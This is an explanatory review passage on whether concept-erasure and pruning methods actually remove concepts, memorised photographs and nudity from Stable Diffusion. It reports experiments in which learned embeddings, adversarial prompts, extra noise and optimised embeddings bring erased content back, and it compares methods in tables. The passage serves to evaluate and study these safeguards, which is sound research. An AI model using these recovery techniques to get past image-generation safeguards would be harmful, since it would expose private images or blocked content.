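Erasure methods may leave different amounts of a concept in the model because they work in different ways. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it, but can still draw it in response to other inputs. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. If churches have been erased this way, a prompt for a church produces the nearest thing the model can still draw, perhaps a barn.

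They tested seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three artists' styles and ten kinds of object, including churches and parachutes. Besides methods described in the previous section, the seven included gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the concept, and task vectors. To use a task vector, developers first train a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then change the original's weights in the opposite direction.

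The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept for each kind of input. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where a higher figure means that erasure did less damage to them. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes weights in the denoiser more broadly.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Half-started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
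|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

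All seven erasure methods appear to work when tested with ordinary prompts. But learned embeddings bring the concept back in 71% of pictures after UCE and in fewer than 1% after gradient ascent. If the embeddings alone had supplied the concept, they should have worked on every model. The gap suggests that UCE left much more of the concept in the weights than gradient ascent did.

General damage could explain part of the gap, because a model that draws everything badly will resist any test. The models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO were much worse at drawing unrelated concepts than the one edited with UCE. But they still drew them recognisably about half the time, so damage can't explain most of the difference.

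For the half-started pictures, the unedited model ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. When the unedited model ran the first 10, the rate rose from 3% to 21% for STEREO but only from 1% to 3% for gradient ascent. STEREO may have left traces of the concept, or the unedited model may just have supplied much of the picture in those 10 steps.

The researchers also hid part of a picture and asked each edited model to fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the unedited model, but it was applied to the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. A score for the filled area alone was lower for every edited model than for the unedited one. ESD-u did better on this score than gradient ascent, although Lu and colleagues classify ESD-u as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction.

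The test with extra noise gives the strongest evidence that erased concepts remain in the model. It adds more random noise than usual during generation, so that the picture can develop in ways it normally wouldn't. Random noise contains nothing about churches or parachutes, yet these concepts came back in more than a fifth of cases after UCE and both versions of ESD. Lu and colleagues chose the best match from several attempts, which raises the rates, but the same selection produced only 1% for STEREO and 3% for gradient ascent, so it can't account for the whole effect. In one example, this test recovered a church that both a learned embedding and an adversarial prompt had failed to bring back.

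They also sketch a proof that extra noise can bring back an erased concept. The proof adds little, because it assumes that the edited model still has weak traces of the concept.

Finally, Lu and colleagues looked at what the models drew instead as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the replacements tended to converge on one alternative, while both versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, though they acknowledge that a model that only avoids the concept could also converge on one alternative.

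They also acknowledge that the division is not absolute. STEREO and task vectors resisted some tests and did worse on others, so a single test can't establish that a method has destroyed a concept.

### Pruned models and memorised images

Memorised images allow the best-controlled test of what remains in a model. A particular photograph is too detailed for a model to generate by chance, and for comparison, testers can easily find photographs the model has not memorised.

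Kowalczuk and colleagues used images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces almost exactly when given their training captions. They examined two existing methods that are meant to prevent this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. NeMo disables neurons in the cross-attention layers that react unusually strongly to a memorised prompt. Wanda removes individual weights in other layers. Both methods are based on the assumption that the model stores a memorised image in a small part of the network.

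The researchers first gave each edited model the original captions. They then used software to alter the text embeddings, with a fixed limit on the effort, to see whether the images would come back. This second step requires full access to the weights. An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten pictures, each generated with a different seed, scored above 0.7 on the copy-detection model SSCD.

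| Model and images | Reproduced from the prompt | Reproduced from an altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, images not memorised | 0% | 0% |
| NeMo, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| ESD, memorised images | 11% | 98% |
| Full fine-tuning, memorised images | 0% | 2% |

Wanda appeared to have removed every memorised image when the model was tested with prompts alone. The altered embeddings brought most of them back, while the same limited search reproduced almost none of the images that the model had not memorised (0% in the paper's table, 2% in its text). ESD did no better than NeMo, but its developers designed it to remove general concepts, not individual images.

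The result depends on limiting the search. Memorised images typically needed about a fifth of the limit, whereas reliably reproducing ordinary photographs took about ten times the limit. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose the limit after comparing the two groups, so another model might need a different one, although the gap here is so wide that the exact choice hardly matters.

They also tried to recover pictures that the model had generated from ordinary prompts. These needed up to four times the limit, even though the model could draw them. The test therefore detects something more specific than a general ability to draw a certain kind of picture.

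But even the limited search supplies some of the image itself. It raised the average SSCD score of the non-memorised images from 0.17 to 0.48. Many of them might have counted as copies at the threshold of 0.5 that some other studies use.

The images were also easier to recover after pruning with NeMo than with Wanda. After NeMo, a single small adjustment to the embedding brought back 73% of them, while after Wanda, half of the permitted effort brought back 49%. Wanda may have removed part of what the model needed to generate them.

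Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the share of reproduced images rose from 6% to 100% after NeMo and from 0% to 53% after Wanda.

### Are memorised images confined to a few weights?

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that each memorised image depends on a few weights that developers could find and delete. If it did, pruning would be an attractive safeguard.

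For one memorised image, searches from 100 random starting embeddings all reproduced the image. The embeddings they found stayed widely scattered instead of converging on one region. Preventing the original caption from producing the image therefore leaves many other embeddings that still can.

In the layers that NeMo and Wanda use, the network's activity also varied about as much between embeddings for this one image as between prompts for different memorised images.

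The weights that each pruning method identified as responsible depended on the embedding. Wanda's selections for different embeddings overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by more than 80% in all but the first layer, partly because NeMo found no weights to remove in three of the seven layers and the researchers counted that as perfect agreement.

These results show that the two methods don't find all the responsible weights. They don't rule out a small complete set, since Kowalczuk and colleagues concentrated on the layers where the methods work, and much of the analysis concerns embeddings for a single image. When they pruned 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1%, the memorised images disappeared, but the model became much worse at making pictures in general.

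### A more durable way to remove an image

Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they adjusted all the denoiser's weights. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that reproduce a memorised image and trained the model to respond to those embeddings with images that have similar content but aren't copies. They also trained it on ordinary images to preserve its other abilities.

After five passes through the training material, the limited search could recover only 2% of the images, which the paper attributes to a single heavily duplicated picture. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, so image quality did not suffer. The recovery rate rose only to 3% when the researchers then trained the model further on other pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the method left 6% of the images recoverable. SISS, an earlier method for removing individual training images, left 39% recoverable on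 Stable Diffusion 1.4.

This success also strengthens the case against pruning. The same limited search failed on the same images once the model's weights had changed enough, so its success on the pruned models cannot be explained just by the images being easy to reproduce, even though many are plain product photographs. The pruned models must have supplied much of each picture, because the altered embeddings could not have supplied all of it within the search's limit.

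The results for template memorisation show why a control also matters after removal. A test that compared only the foreground of each picture recovered 35% of the template images after NeMo, 24% after Wanda and 7% after full fine-tuning. The rate was also 7% for images that the model had not memorised, so the apparent recoveries after fine-tuning may all be false alarms.

The method takes more computation than pruning. Developers also need to know first which images the model has memorised, so the method can't remove a private photograph that nobody has identified.

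### The missing control for nudity

For nudity, the equivalent control would be a model trained on the same data without any nudity, since another photograph can't serve that purpose. A tester could apply the same limited search to this control and to a model that had nudity erased after training. If the second model produced nudity much sooner, it would have kept something that the control never learned.

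*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) treats the output of a model retrained without images of the concept as the ideal result of erasure, but the researchers couldn't afford to train one. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity. They also left out abstract concepts such as violence, for which it would be hard to decide which training images to remove.

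The models that Friedrich and colleagues trained on filtered images come closest to this control. The main one still produced nudity in 2.7% of its test pictures. So even if erasure worked perfectly, and a model behaved as though it had never trained on nude pictures, it might still produce some nudity.

But the filtered model had probably trained on some nude images. Of the 7.85 million images that LlavaGuard passed, at least two of the three other judges flagged 1.0% as unsafe. That is about 78,500 images, compared with the 96,000 that LlavaGuard removed. Some may be false alarms and many may show something other than nudity, but the 2.7% can't serve as the rate for a model trained without any nudity. The stricter collection, which left out every image that any of the four judges flagged, would make a better control.

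Friedrich and colleagues have made their trained models available for research, so other teams could run a version of this test without training new models. They could erase nudity from the model trained on the most contaminated data and compare it with the one trained on the strictest collection. Running the same search on the contaminated model before erasure would show how easily it succeeds there. The models share a design and a text encoder, so a large difference in the effort the search needs would be good evidence about the weights.

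Without such a comparison, the many successful attacks on nudity erasure show that the safeguards are weak, but they are weaker evidence of what the models retained. Retained knowledge of nudity is still the most likely explanation for many of these successes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on a lot of pornography, and an erasure method that mostly changes the response to a few words is unlikely to remove the rest of what the model learned from it. This explanation is less certain for methods that change the weights more deeply, and for attacks that use a freely adjustable embedding or a reference picture.

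### When a leak is evidence of retained knowledge

A leak is strong evidence that a model has retained the leaked content if the same input, or the same amount of effort, fails to produce that content from a comparable model that never learned it. Without that comparison, a leak can still be strong evidence if the input is too small or too unrelated to supply the content, and the content is too specific for the model to compose from other things it has learned. A near-exact copy of a private photograph generated from a short caption meets both conditions, as does a model that had stopped generating Iron Man but does so again after training on unrelated pictures.

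Other leaks are evidence only of a weak safeguard. If a euphemism gets past a word filter and the model draws a nude, we learn nothing new about the weights, because the filter never changed them. If a model draws a unicorn by combining a horse and a horn after the concept of a unicorn has been erased, the erasure didn't cover every description, but the model may or may not have kept the concept. Either leak is a failure for a company that has promised to block certain pictures. The difference between a weak safeguard and content retained in the weights matters more to someone who has asked for a photograph to be deleted, or to a court deciding whether the weights contain a copy.

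Some apparent leaks don't show that the model retained the content or that its safeguard failed. If the judge flags an image by mistake, nothing has leaked. If software is allowed to adjust an embedding without limit until it reproduces a chosen photograph, success mainly shows that the embedding can hold a photograph. An editing tool that returns a picture the user uploaded may have retained nothing, and its safeguard has failed only if the rules require it to check uploads.
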